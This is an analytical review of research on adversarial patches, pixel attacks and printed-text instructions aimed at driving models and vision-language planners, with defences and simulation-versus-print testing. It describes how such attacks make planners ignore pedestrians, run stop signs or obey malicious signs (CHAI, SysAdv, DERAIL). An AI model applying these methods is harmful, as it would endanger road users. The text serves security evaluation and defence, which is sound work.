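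3. combines the differences in the loss J into an estimate, gradient ≈ 1/(2Nσ) × Σ [J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ)] · εᵢ, where σ sets how faint the copies are;
4. moves the patch a small step against this gradient.

The paper's printed formula omits the 2, which only changes the step size. If adding a pattern gives a loss of 0.52 and subtracting it gives 0.48, the program subtracts a little of that pattern from the patch. If both losses are equal, the pattern has no influence.

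The gradient estimate is very crude because the patch has 786,432 colour values and each round uses only 20 random patterns. Even for a perfectly smooth loss, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would typically be about √(20 / 786,432), or 0.005. Most of each step is therefore noise, and progress depends on small improvements adding up over 150 rounds.

The stated 6,000 queries also seem too low, because they count each candidate patch only once. The method uses expectation over transformation, with five randomly shifted and recoloured copies of each candidate. If each copy required its own query, as the description implies, the search needed 30,000.

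### The bus shelter and the billboard

The experiment used two scenes in CARLA. In one, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch is on a bus shelter. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right lane beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the planner recommend turning right.

The three planners connect images and language differently. Dolphins feeds image features into its language model at several stages, OmniDrive passes image features through a small translation network, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before making a decision. All figures in the table are percentages of frames.

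| Planner | Unsafe advice without patch | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Unsafe advice, both scenes | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 92.3 → 21.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 89.7 → 34.8 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 → 48.2 |

At the crosswalk, LeapVAD mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but gave unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. This suggests that a planner can notice a person and still recommend accelerating. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", which would also match "there is no pedestrian".

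The paper describes the experiments as closed loop, but all its results are frame-by-frame scores of the planner's advice. It reports no collisions or changes in the car's path, and it doesn't explain how a sentence would become a steering command. The results therefore show component-level failures, but they don't show that any of the planners would have driven into the pedestrian or the barrier.

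The longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the planner and scene, with frames half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not stop the attack. That is plausible, but the timings are inconsistent. The billboard is visible for 80 metres, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h. That is enough time for seven frames, but LeapVAD's longest unsafe runs on the highway averaged 7.8. The speed, the distance or the sampling interval must have been different.

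The experiments lack a random-patch control. The baselines of 3.8–6.3% come from drives with no patch, and the search starts from random noise. A panel of coloured noise beside the road may confuse these planners on its own, so the comparison with the baselines does not show how much the search added, which matters because the gradient estimate is so crude.

### Using a patch on a different planner

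An attacker may not know which planner a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) designed a patch for each of the same three planners and tested it on the other two, with five trials per combination. As in the other study, they sampled frames from each approach and scored the planners' advice. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk.

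| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

A single patch designed for all three planners succeeded in 63.5–69.8% of frames, so using a different planner offered little protection in this test. However, every patch was tested in the scenes it was designed for.

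The "transfer rates of 73–91%" in the abstract are ratios of a patch's success on another planner to its success on the original one, not success rates. The LeapVAD patch did slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so that ratio should be 1.01 by the paper's formula. The paper prints 0.85, which results from dividing by OmniDrive's figure instead.

This error affects the paper's explanation that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use image encoders based on CLIP. With the correct ratio, transfer is stronger between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which matches the success rates in the table. Even without the error, three planners would be too few to establish the cause.

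The two studies also report different results for OmniDrive. Both used the same simulator, town, patch size and search settings, but a patch designed for OmniDrive succeeded in 71.8% of crosswalk frames in one and 84.4% in the other. This difference is far larger than the gaps between the three planners in the first study, so that study's ranking of them isn't reliable.

### Changing the choice among candidate paths

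Bouzidi and colleagues attacked planners that score candidate paths and follow the highest-scoring one. Their method, DERAIL, exploits cases where a dangerous candidate scores only slightly lower than a safe one. DiffusionDrive refines 20 standard paths and scores them. The three versions of GTRS choose from 4,096 paths (GTRS-DP), 8,192 (GTRS-Aug) and 16,384 (GTRS-Dense).

Suppose there are two candidates. One stops after 10 metres and scores 2.0, and the other continues for 30 metres and scores 1.8. The planner stops. Raising the second score to 1.9 changes nothing, so the choice provides no gradient. DERAIL therefore replaces the choice, during the search only, with a weighted average of all candidates:

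average path = Σ pathᵢ × exp(β·scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(β·scoreⱼ).

With β set to 1, increasing the second score lengthens the average path from 19.0 to 19.5 metres, so the search now has a signal that it is moving in the right direction. Once the second score passes 2.0, the real planner switches and its path jumps from 10 to 30 metres.

DERAIL's loss rewards three kinds of behaviour: driving far ahead without moving sideways, drifting towards the edge of the road, and braking abruptly. It doesn't use the positions of other vehicles, so a collision results only if something is in the way. The three behaviours also conflict. Without the braking term, the collision rate rose for three of the four planners, including from 48.7% to 57.0% for GTRS-Dense, so a tester interested only in collisions could leave it out.

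Targeting the planned path causes more collisions than only disrupting the network. DERAIL, which targets the path, caused collisions in 38.4% of cases when tested on DiffusionDrive, compared with 21.0% for an attack that maximised the planner's training loss under the same limit on pixel changes.

### Pixel changes and patches

The table gives collision rates in NAVSIM and the percentage by which each attack reduced the planning score.

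| Planner | Collisions, pixel attack | Score loss, pixel attack | Collisions, patch | Score loss, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 60.0% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 80.1% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 72.9% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 39.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 3.3% |

GTRS-DP lost the most under pixel changes and the least under patches, so a pixel attack is a poor guide to which planner a patch will affect.

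Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the weaker patch results to the use of one pattern for many scenes. But in another of their experiments, a single pixel change applied to every frame still lowered the four planners' scores by 28% to 76%, which suggests that reusing one pattern is only a small part of the explanation. A more important reason is probably that the pixel attack can alter the whole front image, while the patch covers half of the box around one vehicle. The scenes also differ, because the patch test requires a vehicle 5 to 10 metres away. This may be why GTRS-Dense's collision rate without an attack is 7.9% in one test and 0.7% in the other.

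GTRS-Dense's small loss under patches is weak evidence of robustness. On one drive that the paper presents as representative, a patch lowered its score by 26.2%. The search may also have been too weak, because GTRS-Dense combines several scores, including predictions of collisions and road departures, while DERAIL's average path uses only the score for imitating human drivers. An attack that used all the scores might do more damage.

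The pixel changes transferred poorly between planners. A change designed for GTRS-DP reduced that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but it reduced GTRS-Dense's score only from 0.86 to 0.78. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family. They point to differences in image resolution and network design as an explanation.

The paper calls NAVSIM's evaluation closed loop, but each test covers only one four-second plan. Such a test can show that a pattern turns a safe plan into one that would hit a recorded vehicle, but not how often the car would crash, because the next plan might correct the error or repeat it. The results also favour the attacker, since each patch was optimised and tested on scenes from the same drive.

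### A stop sign that isn't there

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make vision-language models report a stop sign on an ordinary street. They used the first frame of each of 992 nuScenes scenes and asked each model to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision.

Their program never queries the target model during the search. It asks GPT-4o to suggest a suitable surface in the photograph for the patch, and generates a second image that matches the target description. It then adjusts the patch until several openly available CLIP encoders give the patched photograph and the second image similar embeddings. At each step, it also crops the image at random, always keeping the patch in view, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one framing. The method assumes that the target model's encoder will respond similarly.

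With a PhysPatch patch, GPT-4o reported the stop sign in 40.3% of images, GPT-4.1 in 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%. GPT-4o also judged the answers. Without a patch, none of the 12 models tested reported the sign in any image. The best earlier method reached 34.3% on GPT-4o, so most of the effect doesn't depend on what PhysPatch adds. PAD, a defence designed for patches, cut PhysPatch's rate on GPT-4o to 16.8%.

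All 12 models tested were general-purpose ones, although the title refers to autonomous driving systems. Guo and colleagues left out driving models such as Dolphins because they consider these too closely fitted to particular datasets. In the main test, each patch covered about 1% of one photograph and could change each colour value by at most 16/255. The result is a faint tint on an existing surface, computed for a single camera position, and it would be hard to print accurately. The researchers also tried the attack in ten real street scenes, and the paper illustrates one success. This trial can show that the attack is possible, but it is too small to give a useful success rate for a moving car.

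### Printed text that a planner treats as an instruction

A vision-language planner can also fail because it reads a sign correctly and obeys it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with readable signs. Their program used only the target model's answers to search for wording and colours that worked across many images. This search involved far fewer variables than one over a patch with hundreds of thousands of colour values.

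In the driving test, a car stands at a crosswalk while pedestrians cross, and the correct answer is to brake. The attack targeted DriveLM, which asks a model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. On images that the search had not used, adding a sign raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 2.1% to 81.9% with GPT-4o, a gain of about 80 percentage points. With the smaller model InternVL2.5, which often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, the rate rose by only 18 points, from 33.1% to 51.3%.

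Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs carried over better to new images with GPT-4o because it reads text more reliably. If so, improving a model's vision could make this attack stronger. In one example, however, GPT-4o ignored a sign but followed another with the same word in different colours.

The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car, whose model chose a command such as "continue" or "stop" for each camera image. The signs succeeded at least 87% of the time. This test provides better physical evidence than the DERAIL and PhysPatch tests because the car's own camera filmed real signs. But a small robot on a test course has much less to respond to than a car in traffic.

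A planner can't ignore all text, because it has to obey real road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this difficulty "trust boundary confusion". The paper notes that text can mislead a planner without being malicious. A parking sign, for example, may be irrelevant to the planner's task. A useful test should therefore include genuine instructions and irrelevant signs as well as deceptive ones, and count how often the planner ignores a sign it should obey.

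### NutVLM as a defence

In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against patches and pixel changes. A small network reconstructs each block of the camera image, with large errors where the content is unusual. If the errors are concentrated in one area, NutVLM treats that area as a patch and covers it in grey. If they are spread out, it treats them as a pixel attack and adds a few words to the planner's prompt, chosen to make the prompt match the image more closely.

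The researchers tested it mainly on Dolphins, using questions about driving scenes and an existing attack called CADA at four strengths. The abstract reports an improvement of 4.89%, but this equals the sum of two gains on different tests. Under patches, the average score for answers about traffic signs rose 3.83 points, from 52.5 to 56.3. Under pixel changes, the average over six kinds of question rose 1.06 points, from 43.7 to 44.8.

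Both averages include images without an attack, and for pixel changes, those images showed the largest gain, 1.8 points. Under the strongest pixel attack, switching on NutVLM lowered the score for questions about traffic lights from 59.0 to 54.8, and the small average gain does not justify that drop.

The detector correctly identified clean images, patches and pixel attacks in 71.9% of cases on the driving data. Speed is another problem, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers over 30 metres between answers from Dolphins. The model processed 0.46 frames per second without the prompt correction and 0.44 with it, so the correction slows it only slightly.

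None of the attacks was designed to get past NutVLM. Peng and colleagues call CADA adaptive because it targets driving models, but the test used existing CADA images, which weren't designed to fool the new detector. A harder test would give the attacker access to NutVLM and include the detector's errors in the loss, so that the search favours patches that the small network can reconstruct. Until someone runs that test, the results show only that NutVLM gives modest protection against attackers who don't know about it.

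## Running the complete driving system

Fernandez and colleagues scored their planners' advice frame by frame, without testing what a car would have done with it. Testing that requires running the complete driving system, in which a tracker, planning rules and a controller process the driving model's output before the car acts on it. These parts often prevent a model's error from affecting the car, but sometimes they prolong the error.

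### Five attacked stop signs and no missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested patterns that hide stop signs from a detector. They chose the three attacks with the best published results against four detectors. These were RP2 (the method from the stop-sign dispute) and two later methods, SIB and FTE.

Wang and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres away. From the videos, they measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL. In each frame, their program took the correct detection from the simulator and deleted it with a probability equal to the detector's miss rate for the printed sign at that distance. The rest of the driving system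 was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and ordinary controllers. For each attack, the car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine bands. The figures for tests without a pattern are derived from the paper's detection rates.

| Detector | Attack | Missed with pattern | Missed without pattern | Runs past the stop line |
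|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The car never crossed the stop line, a result that has become a standard argument for closed-loop testing. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), for instance, makes this argument and cites the misdetection rate of over 70%. But that rate overstates the attacks' effect. YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres, so RP2's attack gain was only about 5 percentage points. The largest gain was 15 points, for FTE on YOLOv5.

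The result for YOLOv2 at the higher speeds is also doubtful. The car needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv2 detected nothing at that distance. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues include only cases where the car always stops without an attack, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. This conflicts with their first experiment, where they report no violations for those combinations.

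### How the tracker and the brakes saved the stop

A tracker filters out brief errors with two settings. It creates a track only after H detections in a row, which removes most phantom objects, and deletes a track only after R frames without a matching detection, which keeps the track through short gaps in detection. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended values of 6 and 60 frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second. With these values, to erase a sign that the car is already tracking, an attack has to hide it for two uninterrupted seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres.

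Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate of over 98%, because hiding the sign in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. But even a 98.3% success rate is insufficient if misses are independent, because the sign would then stay hidden for 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time. A rate that high is also not always necessary. An attack that hides the sign in every frame beyond 15 metres and never closer could have a much lower overall rate and still make the car fail to stop at the line.

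What matters is whether the tracker has the sign when the car reaches its last chance to brake. The minimum braking distance is

d = v² / 2a,

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. With hard braking at 6 m/s², d is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in every frame beyond 25 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, however, the detector found it in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph, a camera with 30 frames per second records 11 frames in those five metres. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, as Apollo's does, the chance of at least one such run is about 98%. Most of the sign's success came at distances where the car did not yet have to decide anything.

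This calculation and the simulation both assume that misses are independent, since the simulation deleted detections at random. Real misses tend to cluster, and a cluster just before the braking point could keep the tracker from picking up the sign. The simulation may therefore have understated how dangerous the attacks are.

The outcome also depends on how hard the car can brake. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. Under gentle braking, violations occurred with the FTE sign for YOLOv5 in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% using those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, there were none. However, the comparison did not include an unaltered sign as a control. YOLOv5 detected the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so some of the gently braking cars might have run the line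 even without the pattern.

### SysAdv: optimising for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then used the same reasoning to design stronger adversarial signs. Their method, SysAdv, averages an existing attack's loss over a different set of views and changes nothing else.

One change concerns the size of the sign in the image. FTE samples sizes evenly, but a car at constant speed doesn't record them evenly. The sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. With the camera and the 0.75-metre sign from the earlier example, one metre of driving enlarges the image by less than 1 pixel at 30 metres and by about 8 pixels at 10 metres. The car therefore records many frames with the sign near 25 pixels, its width at 30 metres, and few with it near 75, its width at 10 metres. Differentiating the number of frames with respect to s gives the correct weights:

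p(s) ∝ 1/s².

A size of 25 pixels gets nine times the weight of a size of 75.

The other change limits the range of distances. The lower limit is the minimum braking distance, because a detection any closer comes too late for the car to stop in time. The upper limit is the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign. Narrowing the range helps because it is hard to make a single pattern work at every size. In a simulated test of RP2, a pattern designed for sizes of 30 to 100 pixels had an average success rate of 70.5%. A pattern designed for 30 to 416 pixels averaged 51.9% and almost never worked between 5 and 20 metres.

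The researchers printed and filmed the new signs and repeated the simulated drives. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Size weights only | Distance limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
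| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average rose from 0% to about 72%. An attack's overall success against the detector is a poor guide to whether the car will run the line. YOLOv5 missed the sign made for it in 62.3% of frames, and the car ran the line every time at 35 mph. YOLOv2 missed the original RP2 sign in 71.2% of frames, yet the car never ran the line.

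Slower cars were safer because they can brake later, when the sign appears large and is hard to hide from the detector. At 25 mph, the attack has to hide the sign until the car is about 10 metres away, but the new sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and caused no violations. With a total variation penalty added, it fooled YOLOv5 in 42% of frames in that range, and 10% of runs ended in a violation, as shown in the table.

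Wang and colleagues also applied SysAdv to a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. Collisions rose from 47% of runs with the original pattern to 82% with the SysAdv version. The original pattern, an existing attack, already caused many system-level failures, so the paper's finding that existing attacks cause none holds only for the stop signs. The T-shirt test had no control with plain clothing, and the researchers inserted these patterns digitally.

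The stop-sign results are better evidence because the detection rates come from printed signs filmed on a real road. But the attacks were white-box, nobody drove a real car past the signs, and some production cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view.

### When a tracker prolongs an error

A tracker with a long memory retains false tracks as well as real ones. Jia and colleagues exploited this by slightly shifting a vehicle's detected box instead of erasing it. The tracker then calculates a false sideways speed from the shifted box. After the attack ends, the false track can last for up to R frames, or two seconds, and the real vehicle may need H new detections before it gets its own track.

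On 20 recorded clips, this took two to three manipulated frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while erasing the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The researchers hand-picked the clips from a sample of 100 and changed the images digitally. They examined only the tracker's output, so the test doesn't establish how a car would have responded. The results do show that raising R, an obvious defence against hidden signs, can make phantom vehicles last longer.

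A tracker can also lose correct information without any attack. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. The system had first detected her 5.2 seconds before impact. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) summarises the official investigation, which found that the system kept changing its classification of her. Each change cleared her tracking history, and the system failed to predict that she would continue across the road.

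### How rules and controllers overrule a network

End-to-end systems may have no separate tracker, but they often have other filters. Of the three systems that Wong and colleagues attacked in CARLA, NEAT's network predicts waypoints, Rails's predicts control commands, and TCP's predicts both.

TCP and NEAT use a PID controller to turn waypoints into steering. The controller adds three terms, which depend on the current error in direction, the accumulated error and its rate of change. Both systems also have a GPS-based rule to ignore the waypoints and steer towards the next target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

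Wong and colleagues designed steering patches to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road and to make it drive straight ahead on a right turn. The patches changed the networks' predictions but not the cars' paths. To find out why, the researchers switched off the rules. They also replaced the network's predicted direction with a constant wrong one to test whether any false prediction could change a car's path.

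| False direction comes from | Rules on | Rules off |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, TCP | stays in lane | leaves lane |
| Patch, NEAT | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Constant wrong direction, TCP and NEAT | stays in lane | leaves lane |

The rules alone stopped the attack on TCP. Something else was enough to stop the attack on NEAT, and Wong and colleagues suggest it was the PID controller. But the same controller passed on the constant wrong direction, so it doesn't block false predictions in general. A more likely explanation is that the patch was too weak, since it made NEAT predict a gentler right turn, not a left turn or a straight line.

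The GPS rules prevent steering attacks on TCP at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. They aren't a general defence, because the remaining locations may still be vulnerable, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors even without an attack. The rules also compare only directions, so they don't apply to a plan to stand still. This probably explains why the stopping patches worked on all three systems. Rails has no GPS input, but Wong and colleagues didn't test steering patches on it.

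The stopping results depend on the lighting correction, without which the patch did not stop TCP. The researchers first tried to model how CARLA's daylight changes the colours. They eventually switched off lighting effects on the patch, so that the sun did not change its colours, and varied its brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10% during the search. This makes the patch more like an illuminated screen than a poster. The experiment shows that the three systems will stop if the cameras record roughly the intended colours, but a printed poster in sun or shade might not produce them.

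A patch that changes during the drive may get past filters that stopped a fixed one. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle displayed patches and switched between them based on how the ego vehicle moved. The researchers report that the patches redirected both TCP and SimLingo, a planner built around a language model, at high rates. This doesn't contradict Wong and colleagues' result on TCP, because their patches could not respond when the car corrected its course.

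A test on a real car can still leave out part of the driving system. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three path-predicting networks live on an Audi Q8. After the perception stage, they altered the 97 numbers that describe the ego vehicle, the lane and nearby road users. The end of the predicted path moved by up to about 8 metres, compared with an error below 0.08 metres without the attack. But the predictions never reached the car's controls, so the test doesn't show whether a rule or controller would have rejected them.

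### Two pedestrians and a flower

*Dynamic Deception* examines whether an error has more effect when it lasts longer. The researchers replaced the stop sign at a junction in CARLA with pedestrians wearing T-shirts designed to look like a stop sign to the planner. They hid the pattern in a picture of a red camellia. They developed it on YOLOv5 and tested it on SimLingo, the only one of 27 available driving systems that reliably stopped at stop signs.

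A single T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, so the researchers also split the pattern between two pedestrians, positioned so that the halves lined up in the camera image. In some runs the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped completely while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign.

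| Clothing | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain camellia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary shirts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between walking and standing pairs with the pattern is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03). The difference between the pattern and the plain flower could easily be chance (p = 0.65), and even the comparison with ordinary shirts gives p = 0.14. The experiment therefore supports the claim that movement matters, but not the claim that the optimised pattern does. The paper applies the test only to counts of detections, and detections within a run are not independent.

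Those counts predicted the car's behaviour poorly. SimLingo reported a stop sign more often for the standing pair with the pattern (25.8 times per run) than for the walking pair (22.3 times), but only the walking pair stopped the car. The researchers suggest that a pattern in view for longer slows the car before the junction, so that further reports of a stop sign can bring it to a halt. They also acknowledge that pedestrians near the road make the system more cautious. With no pedestrians, SimLingo still reported a stop sign six times per run, apparently because the car was approaching a junction.

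### A detector in front of the driving model

A designer can check the images before the driving model receives them, rather than relying on later modules to absorb an error. *AD²* does this for interference with the cameras. Its small network summarises two successive frames from three overlapping cameras. One part checks whether the cameras agree with each other, and another checks whether the scene has changed plausibly between frames. The network then labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or digitally added ghost objects.

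The researchers first measured the damage without the detector. Continuous blur reduced TransFuser's CARLA driving score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring about two frames per second still reduced it to 36. InterFuser has a safety controller that limits risky commands, and its score usually fell less. But this caution made it so slow that, even with no attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It scored higher under some attacks than it did without one. Each score appears to come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

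The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. It had trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and all test samples came from one route. With no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

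AD² would probably not detect a printed patch, because a physical object looks consistent across cameras and changes smoothly as the car approaches. The paper doesn't test printed patches or attackers who know about the detector. It also doesn't settle what the car should do after an alarm. It suggests a safe halt, but the attacker may want the car to stop.

### Locating the module that stopped or passed on an error

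A tester who knows only that the car drove safely can't tell whether a reliable safeguard or a lucky setting prevented the failure. Wan and colleagues developed a method for tracing failures by replacing a module's output with the correct answer and repeating the drive. The simulator knows the true positions of all objects, so it can stand in for perception, prediction and localisation. It can also stand in for the controller by moving the car exactly along the planned path. Only the planner has no perfect substitute. Combined with the tests of Wong and colleagues, the method gives the following procedure:

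1. Repeat the drive with and without the pattern, and record the output of every module. Compare the two at the same position and speed of the car, because the timing will differ.
2. If the car drives safely, follow the error from the driving model towards the wheels until it disappears. Switch off the module where this happens and repeat the drive. If the car now fails, that module was the filter.
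3. If it still doesn't fail, feed a large constant error into the next module. This shows whether that module blocks errors in general or whether the pattern was just too weak.
4. If the car fails in the original test, replace every module except the planner with the correct answers. If the failure remains, the planner is at fault.
5. Otherwise, replace one module at a time and look for the replacement that prevents the failure.
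6. Repeat the drive with that module corrected only from a certain moment onwards, and halve the remaining interval each time. This finds the last moment at which a correct output would have prevented the failure.

A module that sends ten messages per second produces 1,200 in a two-minute drive, but 11 repeats are enough to find the decisive one because each repeat halves the number left to search. In tests on real software faults and faults the researchers inserted, Wan and colleagues' tool always identified the right module and identified the right message in over 98% of cases. None of the faults came from adversarial patterns.

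The method can mislead when two modules contribute to a crash. If correcting either perception or prediction would prevent the crash, the tool identifies perception as the cause because it checks perception first. If both need correcting, replacing only one won't prevent the crash. A tester should therefore try replacing every module individually, and then in pairs.

Other methods can narrow the search for the cause of a failure. *MoDitector* (2025) measures each module's own error shortly before the failure. For the controller, this is the difference between planned and actual movement. *ROCAS* (2024) also looks for the configuration setting that led to an accident, such as a braking threshold. For systems that combine sensors, *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) replaces the fusion method with one that picks the most accurate sensor, holds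 other influences constant, and checks whether the collision still happens.

End-to-end networks are harder to examine because many have no intermediate output that a simulator could correct. UniAD is an exception because it tracks objects and predicts their movement. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) can therefore separate collisions in which UniAD missed the object from those in which tracking and prediction worked but the planner failed. If a network outputs only waypoints, a tester can tell whether the waypoints, the rules or the controller caused the failure, but not which part of the network was wrong.

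## Comparing rendered patterns with printed ones

Many of the patterns in the driving tests so far existed only on a computer, but a car on the road would encounter a printed one. The realism gap is the difference between what a simulated test predicts and what happens with real objects and cameras. Testers measure this gap for a pattern's appearance by comparing photographs of the printed pattern with renderings of it from the same viewpoints.

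### Photographing and rendering the same view

The tester

1. photographs the object without the pattern from many sides and reconstructs it;
2. prints the pattern, attaches it, and photographs it from a range of distances and angles;
3. recovers the camera's position and direction for each of these photographs;
4. renders the pattern from exactly that position;
5. runs the same model on both images and notes whether each one makes it fail.

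For the third step, a program usually matches points between photographs, as it does when building a Gaussian-splatting scene. If that fails, rearranging the earlier formula for the width of a sign's image gives the distance to an object of known size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.75-metre sign that appears 50 pixels wide is 1,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 15 metres away. The formula doesn't give the viewing angle. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used it after assembling their frame of position markers incorrectly.

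The tester should compare the images pair by pair, because matching success rates can hide disagreement. Suppose the attack succeeds in 45 of 100 photographs and in 45 of the 100 matching renderings. If these are the same 45 views, each rendering gives the same result as its photograph. If only 10 of the successful views are the same, the results disagree in 70 views, but both success rates are still 45%.

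The number of photographs also matters. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on toy vehicles to hide them from an aerial detector, and the decals failed in all 21 photographs. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%. With no successes in 21 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 13.3%, at 95% confidence, so Shrestha and colleagues rightly don't claim a gap between simulation and reality. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If all photographs from the same position gave the same result, the upper limit would be about 35%.

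### Sources of error

| Source | How it typically shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Photographs and renderings agree from the front and diverge from the side |
| Pixel size | They agree close up and diverge with distance |
| Lighting | The print works at one time of day and fails at another, or fails in glare |
| Ink | The print behaves differently from the rendering even close up, from the front and in good light |
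| Blur | Failures of the attack cluster in frames taken while the camera was moving or out of focus |
| Camera processing | The same print in the same place gives different results with another camera |

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh) separated some of these effects by testing a patch both on paper and digitally in the same indoor scene. Tilting the patch affected both versions similarly, but changing the light affected them differently. The digital patch worked at every brightness, whereas the printed one stopped working once the image became too bright for the camera. A camera with a fixed exposure records anything brighter than its maximum as the maximum. If the maximum is 1 and two areas of a patch have brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.9, doubling the light makes the camera record both as 1, and the contrast between them disappears.

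Coloured light caused an even larger discrepancy. In one comparison, the detector's mean average precision with the patch was 0.40 under a coloured lamp and 0.14 when Schack and colleagues imitated the lamp digitally, so the digital test greatly overstated the attack's effect. Shifting the hue of an image changes every colour by the same angle, so different colours stay different. A blue lamp, however, can make red and black paint look almost the same, because it gives off little red light for the red paint to reflect.

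Ink has a less predictable effect. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were 46% less saturated on average. They then ran the same search twice, once with the measured colours and once with an evenly spaced set of screen colours. In simulation, the measured colours made the patch stronger against three of six segmentation networks (which label every pixel) and weaker against two of four detectors. A tester therefore can't correct for ink by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate.

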